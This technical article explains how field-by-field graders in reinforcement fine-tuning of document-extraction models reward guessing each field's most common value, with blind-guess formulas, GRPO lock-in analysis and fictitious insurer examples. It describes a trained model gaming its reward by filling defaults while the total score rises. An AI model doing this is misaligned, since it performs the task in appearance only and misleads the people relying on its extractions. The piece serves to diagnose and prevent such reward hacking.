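# Base-rate guessing in extraction models tuned with field-by-field credit

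## How a field-by-field grader scores an extracted record

Structured extraction turns a document into a record with a fixed list of named fields. For example, an invoice becomes a date, a currency and a total. Companies now use language models for much of this work, and some train the model further on their own documents by reinforcement learning. The model writes several candidate records for each document, a scoring program compares each candidate with a correct record, and training makes the high-scoring candidates more likely. The program often awards points for each field separately, so a model can earn a large part of the reward by reading the easy fields and entering the most common value in the hard ones.

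Suppose an insurer wants four facts from every damage claim: the currency, whether the claim reports an injury, the date of the incident, and the policy clause, if any, that excludes the damage from cover. In one claim, for a leaking pipe, the amounts are in US dollars, the claimant reports no injury, the date is at the top of the first page, and a letter thirty pages later cites clause 14, which excludes gradual leaks. A model that copies the date and enters "USD", "no" and "absent" without checking any of them gets three of the four fields right and scores 0.75. A model that reads the whole file and finds the letter, but confuses clause 14 with the similar clause 9, also scores 0.75, so it gets no extra credit for reading the file. Most claims cite no exclusion, and on those the unchecked "absent" is correct.

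### Schema, field and reference record

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 370 business documents, defines a schema as a list of fields that gives each one a name, a type and a description in ordinary language. Every document of the same type uses the same schema, so claims from different insurers yield the same fields even when their layouts differ. The output is usually JSON, a text format for named values that other software can read. If a document has no value for a field, the output must contain null, an explicit empty value, and the benchmark credits a correct null like any other correct value. Null can therefore be the most common answer for a field, and a model can guess it as it would any other answer.

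Real schemas often have far more fields than the insurer's. Those in Contextual AI's benchmark *ExtractBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the other ExtractBench, have 13 to 369 fields.

The reference record is the record that the scoring program treats as correct. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, includes a worked example in which the model answers questions about a company's security policy in two fields, `compliant` and `explanation`. Each line of the training file holds a question and the reference values for both fields. Reference values are not guaranteed to be correct. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a tutorial built on military press releases from Afghanistan, counts 197 reference records out of 4,822 that spell the province of Paktia "paktya". Under exact matching, a model that writes the usual spelling loses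 the point on those records.

### Adding up the fields

The scoring program, or grader, is a rule or piece of code that the customer writes to turn an output into a number. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a small one for a record with a name and an email address. A fuzzy text comparison scores the name anywhere from 0 to 1, so a slight misspelling costs little. A string check gives the email 1 if it matches the reference exactly and 0 if it does not. The grader then takes the average:

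score = (name + email) / 2

Per-field credit adds up the points that each field earns on its own. For example, a record with a perfect name and a wrong email scores 0.5. Published examples mostly weight the fields equally. OpenAI's security questionnaire gives half the score to each of its two fields, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also averages a text-similarity score and a label check. Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, trained a 7-billion-parameter extraction model on the mean similarity between output and reference over all expected fields. The press-release tutorial divides the number of matching fields by the total, so its example with three of five values right scores 0.6.

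Whole-record credit gives a score of 1 when every field is right and 0 otherwise. In OpenAI's formula language, a customer can implement it by writing name * email, or the smaller of the two, instead of the average. Both fields then need an exact check, because a fuzzy name score could make the result fractional. On the leaking-pipe claim, whole-record credit cuts the score from 0.75 to 0 for both the lazy record and the careful one with a single mistake.

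OpenAI advises grader designers to favor partial credit and use "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that rises gradually shows the optimizer which changes help. Partial credit is especially useful for a schema with dozens of fields, since a model early in training may never produce a fully correct record. But a field-by-field grader gives credit for each correct field whether or not the model read the document to fill it.

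### Output that cannot be parsed

A language model outputs text, which may not be a record at all. Most graders handle this with a gate, a check that runs before any field comparison and returns 0 if the output does not parse as JSON. One of the tutorial's sample outputs is an ordinary English sentence that names the right province and type of event, but it scores 0 because it has no fields to compare.

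Some designers make the gate stricter than others. Godoy's also rejects records that lack a required field. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), which concerns the neighbouring task of parsing whole pages into structured text, also rejects truncated and badly degenerate output, then gives graded credit to everything that passes. It does this because a response can contain mostly correct text and still be useless to the software that receives it. *RL-Struct* (2025) takes a softer approach, making valid JSON one of several components of the reward. Removing that component caused a sharp drop in valid output.

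A gate can account for much of a training gain. On Godoy's 1,000 held-out tasks, reinforcement learning raised the mean reward from 0.507 to 0.573 and the share of valid JSON from 79.9% to 89.0%. If invalid output scored 0 on these tasks, as it did in training, then dividing the mean reward by the share of valid output gives an average reward per valid record of about 0.63 before reinforcement learning and 0.64 after. This rough calculation, which is not Godoy's, suggests that most of the improvement came from producing more records that parse, with little change in how well the parsed records matched the reference.

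A gate can also arise by accident on the hosted services. OpenAI's platform assigns a score of 0 whenever a customer's Python grader raises an error, so code that crashes on malformed output acts as a gate. Microsoft stops the training job if too many errors occur, so an explicit check is safer. Both companies also let customers attach a JSON schema to the job to constrain the output's structure. None of these measures affects guessing, because a record still parses when the model fills it with common values instead of reading them from the document.

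### Sampling, grading and updating

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model further using these scores. The model produces its own answers and learns from their grades, whereas supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model to reproduce fixed correct answers. OpenAI describes sampling several responses to a prompt, grading each one, and updating the model's weights to make responses like the better ones more likely, then repeating this across the dataset. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, lists structured extraction as a use for this training, alongside code generation and mathematics. According to AWS's *RFT*, the documentation for the same service, users can set the number of candidate responses per prompt from 1 to 32.

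OpenAI's guide does not give the formula behind its updates. The settings for Amazon's service refer to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is also used in *Infinity Parser* (2025), a system for parsing scanned documents. GRPO generates a group of candidate outputs for each document and computes each output's group-relative advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

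Four records sampled for the leaking-pipe claim all correctly give "USD" and "no" but differ in the other two fields.

| Sample | incident_date | exclusion_clause | Per-field score | Advantage | Whole-record score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | clause 14 (right) | 1.00 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | right | absent (wrong) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | right | clause 9 (wrong) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
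| D | wrong | absent (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

With per-field credit, the average score is 0.75. Sample A scores 0.25 above the average and sample D 0.25 below it. B and C score the average, so the update pushes neither of them up or down. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.18, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With whole-record credit, the average falls to 0.25. Sample A is then further above the average, and the wrong date in sample D no longer lowers its score any further.

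The advantage applies to the whole output. Sample A gets a single advantage of +0.25, with no record that the clause was the field that earned it. When every sample in a group has the same score, every advantage is 0 and the document contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A strict gate can cause this on a large schema, because records that all fail to parse all score 0. In Contextual AI's tests, the models produced no valid output on financial reports with 369 fields. OpenAI warns customers more generally that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve at it through this kind of training.

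### Base rates and the running example

The base rate of a value is how often it occurs in a field across all the documents. A field's default value is the one with the highest base rate. Suppose each field is worth a quarter of the score and the insurer's claims have the following make-up. The percentages are fictitious.

| Field | Values across all claims | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| currency | USD in 90% | USD |
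| injury_reported | "no" in 95% | no |
| incident_date | almost always different | none worth guessing |
| exclusion_clause | absent in 70%; otherwise one of twenty equally common clauses | absent |

Reading the claim clearly improves a model's score on the date field, because any one date is right for hardly any claims and each claim states its own date where a model can easily find it. A model has more reason to guess on the exclusion clause, which takes a long search to find. Each of the twenty clauses applies to only 1.5% of claims, so "absent" is correct about 47 times as often as any single clause.

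OpenAI's documentation warns grader designers that datasets in which one label dominates "invite the model to guess that label", and its fine-tuning guide asks for tasks that are "guess-proof". To achieve this, the guide suggests splitting classes into subclasses or turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. That helps less with extraction than with a quiz, because the insurer cannot make its customers' currencies more varied than they are, and the question of whether a claim reports an injury has only two answers. A long list of possible answers doesn't offer much protection either. The exclusion field has twenty-one, and its default is right in 70% of claims. A guessing model's score depends on how unevenly the answers occur and how much weight the grader puts on each field.

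### Where this training is on offer

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to create jobs on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because the guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and the schedule as of August had that model shutting down on 23 October 2026.

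Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models, has continued to offer reinforcement fine-tuning for longer. In June 2026 it was generally available on o4-mini and available by invitation on GPT-5. Microsoft scheduled the base version of o4-mini to retire on 16 October 2026, but promised existing customers they could keep training it until at least 16 April 2027. New customers can instead use Programmed Training, which Brady (2026) announced in public preview on 24 November in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*. The customer writes the training loop, and Foundry runs it on its own processors.

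In February 2026, AWS opened reinforcement fine-tuning on its Bedrock service to two models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and it lets customers supply their own grading code (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). By late August, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed those two and Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. SageMaker AI, Amazon's separate machine-learning service, added twelve more models in March. A company can also train a model without a hosted service. Godoy trained Extract-0 on a single Nvidia H100 GPU for a total of $196.

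## Calculating the score available without reading the document

A customer can calculate the score from guessing before any training, using only the reference records and the grader. The customer counts each field's values in the reference records, null included, and takes the most common one as the default. They then combine the defaults into one record, submit it to the grader for every document, and average the grades. With exact matching, this average is the blind-guess score, the highest expected score for a model that never looks at the document. Picking the defaults on one part of the set and grading them on the rest is safer, because in a small set a value can be the most common by chance.

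The check takes little work, and it can show that a system that ignores its input outscores one that reads it. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer-service requests, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%.

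### The blind-guess formula

For a grader that uses exact matching and adds up the fields:

blind-guess score = Σ (weight of field × highest base rate in field)

The weights add up to 1. A model that never looks at the document cannot tell one document from another, so any value it enters is right exactly as often as that value occurs. Varying the guesses at random earns an average of several base rates, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The expected total is the sum of the expected points for each field, even when the fields are related, so the best blind record is simply the best guess in every field. For the insurer's claims, where any one date is right too rarely to matter, this gives:

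(0.90 + 0.95 + 0 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.6375, or about 0.64

A model scores higher on that field by always entering "absent", which is right 70% of the time, than by guessing at random in proportion to the real frequencies. If it enters "absent" on a random 70% of claims and each of the twenty clauses on 1.5%, it is right only 49% of the time (0.70² + 20 × 0.015²).

Whole-record credit needs a different calculation because it depends on whether the unusual values fall on the same claims. All three defaults are correct at once on 55% to 70% of claims, depending on the overlap. The date, which must also be correct, reduces the blind score for the whole record to almost zero.

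Measured scores for guessing without reading can be higher than the insurer's. In MultiWOZ 2.1, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains, a model records what the user has asked for so far in 30 slots, most of which stay empty. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, calculated that leaving every slot empty gets about 81% of them right. The four purpose-built models they compared got about 97% right, but filled the whole record correctly in only 49% to 53% of turns. *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) proposes scoring each slot only on conversations that involve its subject, so that a model gets no credit for leaving a hotel slot empty while the user books a taxi.

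Each field needs its own base rates. In ContractNLI, a model decides whether a non-disclosure agreement supports, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 fixed statements. This is a classification task, but its answers can be treated as a record with 17 fields. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, count 968 supported, 220 contradicted and 903 unmentioned statements in the test set, so answering "supported" everywhere would be right 46% of the time. Koreeda and Manning (2021) report in *ContractNLI* that giving each statement its own most common answer is right 67.4% of the time. For comparison, four of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 75% and 85% on a sample of one statement from each of 93 test contracts.

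### Two models about 0.05 apart

Suppose the insurer trains two models. The shortcut model reads the date correctly on 98% of claims and enters the default in the other three fields. The reading model tries to read all four. The table shows their scores and how many unusual values each one gets right in 1,000 claims. An unusual value is a currency other than USD, a reported injury or a cited clause. All figures are fictitious.

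| Field | Shortcut model's score | Reading model's score | Unusual values per 1,000 claims | Shortcut model gets right | Reading model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| currency | 0.90 | 0.99 | 100 | 0 | at least 90 |
| injury_reported | 0.95 | 0.97 | 50 | 0 | at least 20 |
| incident_date | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| exclusion_clause | 0.70 | 0.80 | 300 | 0 | at least 100 |
| All fields | 0.8825 | 0.935 | 450 | 0 | at least 210 |

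The minimums assume that all of the reading model's mistakes fall on the unusual claims. If it is instead right on 80% of claims with a clause and 80% of those without, it finds 240 of the 300 clauses.

The two models' scores differ by 0.0525. But the shortcut model gives the same output for every claim in three of the four fields, so the insurer could have filled in those fields without a model. It misses every injury and every exclusion, which are probably the reason the insurer wanted those fields. This barely lowers the average score because the default is right on most claims, and both models get the point on those. On the injury field, even a perfect model could beat the default by only 0.05, which adds 0.0125 to the record's score.

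A customer who sees only the average could easily prefer the wrong model. If the shortcut model's successor reads dates perfectly, its score rises to 0.8875 with no improvement in the fields that need reading. Comparing each field's score with the score its default answer would get avoids this problem. The reading model's 0.80 on the exclusion clause is then a third of the way from 0.70 to a perfect score, which is a much lower but more informative figure than 0.80.

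### How the scoring rule changes the best guess

The best blind guess for a field is the output that earns the most credit on average over the field's real values. This is the most common value only when the grader demands an exact match. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) similarly argues that a forecaster needs to know the scoring function in advance, because it determines which single number to report.

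Suppose the insurer adds a repair cost, which is $200 in 40% of claims, $1,000 in 30%, $5,000 in 20% and $20,000 in 10%. Under exact match, the best guess is $200. If the grader deducts points in proportion to the absolute error, the best guess is the median, $1,000. If it uses the squared error instead, the best guess is the mean, $3,380, although no claim has that cost. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) gives the same rules for absolute and squared error and notes that the best guesses usually differ when the distribution is skewed, as amounts of money tend to be. A designer who counts repeated values to detect guessing therefore needs to know which value the scoring rule favors.

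Similarity scores also change the calculation. The dates 2026-03-14 and 2026-09-02 match in seven of their ten characters, so a grader that scores by the share of matching characters would give 0.7 for guessing one when the other is correct. The insurer's date field adds nothing to the blind-guess score under exact match, but it could add a lot under a fuzzy comparison, such as the one OpenAI offers for text. Running the constant record through the real grader shows how much, though the best constant date under a fuzzy comparison may not appear in any claim.

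F1 is a common score for yes/no fields in which "yes" is rare. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Answering "no" every time gives an F1 score of 0. Answering "yes" every time gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p of "yes", so the F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). On the injury field, where p is 0.05, this is about 0.095. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that always answering "yes" is the best policy for a model with no information, however rare "yes" is. They also showed that a model with accurate probabilities should answer "yes" whenever the probability exceeds half of the best F1 it can achieve. An uninformed model assigns probability p to every case, and its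 threshold is p / (1 + p), which is always below p, so it should answer "yes" every time.

F1 thus gives no reward for a constant "no" but a small one for a constant "yes". Lipton and colleagues discuss tagging medical articles with 26,853 subject labels, where the score is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A model that has lost the information it needs to recognise a rare label can maximise this average by applying the label to a great many articles. However, F1 does reveal when a model misses a rare answer. On ContractNLI, the most-common-answer baseline has an accuracy of 0.674 but an F1 of only 0.083 on contradictions. Koreeda and Manning's trained models reached 0.838 and 0.875 in accuracy, and 0.287 and 0.357 in F1 on contradictions.

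Recall alone is easier to exploit, because it doesn't count wrong entries where the reference has no value. On the exclusion field, it counts only the 300 claims in 1,000 that cite a clause. Answering "absent" scores zero, while writing "clause 14" on every claim scores 5%, and the 700 invented exclusions don't lower that score. If the field accepts a list, a model can name all twenty clauses and score 100%. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes making sure that a model cannot succeed by listing every possible answer. Dey and colleagues criticise a score for dialogue records on similar grounds, since it counts only the slots that the reference fills.

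At least one extraction model has been trained with recall as its reward. *MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on a model that turns images of Chinese laboratory reports into rows with five fields: test name, value, unit, reference range and a flag for abnormal results. The grader matched each output row to a reference row by test name, and the reward was the average recall over the five fields. Average recall rose from 73.31% to 79.45%. The formula divides by the number of reference values and has no term for extra rows, so padding the output with invented rows doesn't lower the score. Padding could lower it if the grader kept only as many rows as the reference contains, because an invented row could then displace a real one.

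An average over five fields does not show which of them improved, and some are easier to guess than others. A laboratory usually reports a given test in the same unit, so a model may be able to fill in the unit from the test's name alone.

### Guessing from the sender or the type of document

A model that recognises only what kind of document it has can use the base rates for that kind. Its best expected score is:

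Σ (share of documents in group × blind-guess score within group)

This score can be much higher than the ordinary blind-guess score. It is never lower, because a model can still enter the overall defaults in every group.

Suppose the first page of each claim shows the date, the insurer's branch and the cause of the damage, and a model reads nothing else. Each branch has its own usual currency, which is right on 99% of its claims. Twenty causes, such as slow leaks, each account for 2% of claims. Each of these causes has a corresponding clause, which excludes the damage in 60% of its claims, and the other 40% cite no exclusion. For the remaining causes, "absent" is right 90% of the time. These figures fit the base rates in the running example. The first-page model enters the corresponding clause for the twenty causes and "absent" for the rest, and is right on 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 78%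 of claims. With "no" for every injury, its average is:

(0.99 + 0.95 + 0.98 + 0.78) / 4 = 0.925

That score is only 0.01 below the reading model's. The guesser also enters the right clause on 240 of the 300 claims that cite one, so counting unusual values no longer reveals that it is guessing. But it enters clause 14 for every slow leak, regardless of what the letter thirty pages later says. In each 1,000 claims, it reports 160 exclusions that do not exist.

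Real document sets have this kind of structure. SROIE is a benchmark of 1,000 scanned receipts, from which models extract the business's name, its address, the date and the total. Receipts from one business share a name, an address and a layout. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) found in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* that 75% of the official test set repeats layouts from the training set. When they split the data so that no business appeared in both sets, F1 fell by an average of 10.5 points for models that use only text and 7.5 points for models that also use the layout or the image. Guessing cannot explain the whole drop, because unfamiliar layouts are also harder to read. The models tested label words printed on the receipt, so they could recognise a remembered address but could not fill in a missing one. A language model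 that generates its output can do both.

Medical imaging offers a cleaner measurement, though not of extraction. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC (the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting half) of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks could also identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common in one hospital's training images as in the other's, the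 networks did better than one trained on equal rates on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

### Testing the usual remedies

OpenAI wants "guess-proof" tasks because lucky guesses make the training signal noisy, since the model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. On the insurer's exclusion field, entering the default earns a steady reward, so luck matters little. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* suggests using finer classes, asking for open-ended answers and penalizing guesses. It also advises customers with skewed data to balance the set or give rare cases more weight. The blind-guess formula shows how much the insurer would gain from finer classes, open-ended answers and balancing.

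Adding classes lowers the blind-guess score only if it splits the default answer, which here is "absent". Splitting each of the twenty clauses into three subclauses leaves the score at 0.64 and only makes the field harder for a model that reads the document. But if 40% of claims contain a coverage letter that cites no exclusion and 30% contain no coverage letter, replacing "absent" with a separate answer for each case lowers the field's blind-guess score to 0.40 and the record's to 0.56. The insurer would need reference records that make this distinction.

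Open-ended answers make blind guessing less effective when every document contains something distinctive to copy. The insurer could replace the currency field with the total as printed, for example "USD 1,240.50". Under exact match, a blind guess at that field would earn almost nothing, and the blind-guessing score for the record would fall from 0.64 to 0.41. Asking for a description of the injury wouldn't help, because the answer would still be "none" on 95% of claims.

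Balancing the data lowers the blind-guess score but discards documents. Starting from 10,000 claims, the insurer can keep all 3,000 that cite a clause and 3,000 of the 7,000 that do not. This cuts the blind-guess score to 0.50 on that field and 0.59 on the whole record, but discards 4,000 claims. Balancing three fields together discards far more. If the fields are unrelated, only 15 of the 10,000 claims have a foreign currency, an injury and an exclusion. Keeping 15 claims for each of the eight combinations would leave 120 claims, with a blind-guess score of 0.375.

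In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed guessable questions from VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos of rooms. In the original benchmark, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Fine-tuning a video model on 10,000 similar questions raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Using answer statistics to remove 54% of the test questions lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The pruned test depends more on the video, but a model can still answer almost a third of it without the video.

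Balancing the training set can also teach the model the wrong base rate. If half of the training claims cite an exclusion, a model that relies on that rate when unsure will report too many exclusions on real claims, where the rate is 30%. A set that is balanced overall can also still be skewed within each branch or cause of damage, so a model that reads only the first page can still use those details to guess. To prevent this, the insurer would have to balance the values within every group the model can recognise.

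## What training does to hard fields and easy fields

The insurer's reading model outscores its shortcut model by about 0.05, so a procedure that compared all possible models would select reading over guessing. Reinforcement learning compares only the records that the current model samples, so the result depends on what the model can already do. Any model can write "absent" from the first step of training but may take a long time to learn to find a letter thirty pages into a file.

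Fields in the same document can differ widely in difficulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 750 images of bank checks. Every generative model with at least 2 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.988 or more on the bank's name, which comes from a short list, but the commercial systems scored 0.468 to 0.795 on the date. The weakest of them on dates, Claude Sonnet 4.5, entered 304 correct dates (99% of the real ones) and 686 false ones. A field's difficulty therefore doesn't lead to default filling by itself, and it is training on the scores that pushes a model towards the default.

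### How the default gets ahead

A toy model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how this push arises. Reduce the exclusion field to two answers: "absent", which is right on 70% of claims, and "excluded", which is right on the other 30%. Let the log-odds of entering "absent" be

b + s·x

- x is a clue from the document, +1 if it points to "absent" and −1 if it points to "excluded". It is right with probability a on both kinds of claim.
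- s is how strongly the answer follows the clue.
- b is a general preference for "absent", which is the same for every claim.

At log-odds of 0, the model enters "absent" half the time, and at log-odds of 4.6, it does so 99% of the time.

Suppose b and s both start at 0 and a right answer earns one point. Increasing b makes "absent" more likely on every claim. This helps on 70% of claims and hurts on 30%, so the average update to b is proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Increasing s moves each answer towards the one the clue indicates. This helps when the clue is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the average update to s is proportional to a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Both updates contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of entering "absent", and this factor is 0.25 at even odds.

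| How often the clue is right (a) | Growth of b | Growth of s | How often "absent" is right when the clue points to "excluded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 21% |

The preference for the default grows faster than the use of the clue whenever a is below 0.7. The last column shows why this threshold equals the base rate. If the clue is right only 60% of the time, "absent" is still the better guess on claims where the clue points the other way. The threshold also equals the base rate when the base rate is different, so a clue about injuries would have to be right more than 95% of the time for its use to grow faster than the preference for the default "no".

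Supervised training has a similar early phase. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck (2024) proved that deep linear networks first learn to reproduce the label frequencies while ignoring the input, and observed the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on images. Removing the bias term, the counterpart of b, does not reliably prevent this, because correlations in the input data can have the same effect.

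Supervised training and reinforcement learning stop strengthening the preference for "absent" at different points. In the toy model, ordinary supervised training changes b in proportion to 0.7 − p, so without a useful clue the model settles at entering "absent" 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning changes b in proportion to 0.4 × p(1 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 100%. Always entering "absent" maximises the reward, since it earns more than guessing in proportion to the real frequencies.

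### Lock-in through sampling

If a model enters "absent" 70% of the time and samples eight records per claim, 94% of the groups of eight contain at least one "excluded". This falls to 57% when the model enters "absent" 90% of the time, and to about 8% at 99%. In the other 92% of groups, all eight records have the same answer, so the model can't learn about the field by comparing them.

Suppose the insurer trains on 10,000 claims, 3,000 of which cite an exclusion, and the model departs from "absent" on a random 1% of samples. In one pass through the data, about 230 groups contain a correct "excluded" and about 540 contain a wrong one. The wrong ones push the model further towards "absent". The real field is harder, because the model must also pick the right clause out of twenty. If it picks at random, only about 12 groups contain a correct clause.

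In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) proved that GRPO's expected push towards a correct answer is proportional to how often the model already produces it. An answer with a probability far below 1/K, where K is the number of samples per prompt, gets almost no push. In their simulation with three correct answers, most of the probability ended up on the one that was likeliest at the start. Their theorem compares several equally correct answers, whereas an extraction field usually has one, so applying it to default values is an inference. The sampling limit still applies to extraction, because a grader cannot reward a value that no sample contains. Their conclusion that a rare answer below the threshold cannot recover is probably too strong for extraction, since what a model learns from one claim can change its answers on others.

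Even at the start of training, the answers sampled for a document often all get the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, sampled eight answers per document from a model that predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. All eight were right on 69.5% of the documents and all eight were wrong on 8.6%, so GRPO could learn only from the remaining 21.9%. An extraction record has more fields, so its total score is less likely to be the same in every sample, but the samples can still all be right or all be wrong on any one field.

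Lock-in also makes it less worthwhile to read better. In the toy model, a small improvement in the clue's reliability raises the expected score by that improvement multiplied by

P("absent" when the clue points to it) − P("absent" when the clue points away from it)

When s is 1 and the model has no general preference for the default (b = 0), the two probabilities are 73% and 27%, so the multiplier is 0.46. Raising b to 4.6 changes the probabilities to 99.6% and 97.3% and reduces the multiplier to 0.023. Better reading then increases the reward by only a twentieth as much, because the answer hardly depends on what the model reads.

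Several features of real training work against lock-in. A larger group helps, since 32 samples at 99% "absent" include another answer about 28% of the time. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also enlarges the advantage of an unusual sample. For right-or-wrong rewards, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the advantage of a correct sample as

√(number of wrong samples / number of correct samples)

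A single correct answer in a group of eight gets √7, or about 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. But a single wrong answer gets −2.65, and on 70% of the claims, any answer other than "absent" is wrong.

The formula also gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a careful reading. Wang and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with a version that gives every correct sample the same advantage. The new version scored higher on two multiple-choice tests, with 71.88% against 65.62% on SAT-Math and 35.43% against 29.53% on AQuA. It scored lower on the open-ended MATH-500, with 53.6% against 56.6%. They suggest that the new version reinforced fewer guesses. The evidence is indirect, partly because the training problems were not multiple-choice questions.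 The SAT-Math gap is probably only four questions, since every SAT-Math score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/64. Guesses were also much less likely to be right than they are on the insurer's claims, since always answering "2" would be right on only 2.69% of the training problems.

Many implementations also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026) sets the strength of this penalty to 0.04. In the toy model without a useful clue, the penalty and the reward balance when the log-odds of "absent" reach 0.4 / 0.04 = 10, a probability of more than 99.99%. If the field is worth only a quarter of the score, they balance at log-odds of 2.5, or about 92%, and nearly half of all groups of eight still contain another answer. Dividing by the standard deviation would usually strengthen the reward relative to the penalty. A designer who relies on this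 penalty to prevent lock-in therefore needs to check how often the model still varies its answers in each field.

Park and colleagues used GRPO to train a vision-language model to name species in photographs, after an initial round of supervised training. On squirrels, GRPO raised overall accuracy from 57.4% to 59.3%. Accuracy on species with more than 100 training images rose from 86.7% to 88.9%, but on species with fewer than 20 it fell from 42.9% to 42.1%. In the published examples, the model gives rare species the names of common ones. On one set of birds, however, accuracy on the rarest species rose from 65.8% to 67.9%. When GRPO began, the squirrel model produced both right and wrong answers on 59% of rare cases, so it could still learn from rare species, but they seldom came up in training.

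### Why the total score keeps rising

A customer who watches only the total score can see steady progress while all this happens. The table shows a fictitious training run that ends with the insurer's shortcut model.

| Field | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| currency | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| injury_reported | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| incident_date | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| exclusion_clause | 0.45 | 0.70 |
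| All fields | 0.725 | 0.8825 |
| Correct clauses found per 300 | 60 | 0 |

The total rises by almost 0.16. Of this, 0.07 comes from the model actually reading the date, and the rest comes from it settling on defaults for the other three fields. Even a chart of the exclusion field alone would look like learning, because the field's score rises from 0.45 to 0.70 while the model stops finding clauses. The final value matches the field's share of the blind-guess score, but the shape of the curve doesn't show this.

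The easy fields can also make it harder to learn the difficult one. Because each record gets a single advantage, a sample that finds clause 14 but misreads the date gets no more credit than one that gets the date right and enters "absent". *GDPO* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also loses information, because a group of two samples with scores of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with scores of 0 and 2. A record that gets both the date and the clause right may therefore receive no larger advantage than one that gets only the date right.

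*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues that an easy reward for correct formatting can quickly reach its maximum, dominate the total and dilute the reward for accuracy. It therefore normalises each reward separately before adding them up. The dilution should be worst while the easy reward still varies between samples. Once every sample in a group earns that reward, it adds the same amount to each score, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. So once the model reliably gets dates right, the update can focus on clauses, but only if the model still tries different answers for them. By then, its preference for the default answer may be too strong for that.

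*RL-Struct* trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write recipes as JSON, and the easy components improved first. The share of valid JSON rose rapidly in the first 100 of 250 steps, while the content improved mostly in the remaining 150. The paper describes this order as emergent, but valid syntax had twice the weight of correct content, so the order was partly built in. Most of the trained model's failures were wrong values in valid JSON or small formatting errors. A list of ingredients has no obvious default value, so this experiment is evidence about the order of learning, not about guessing.

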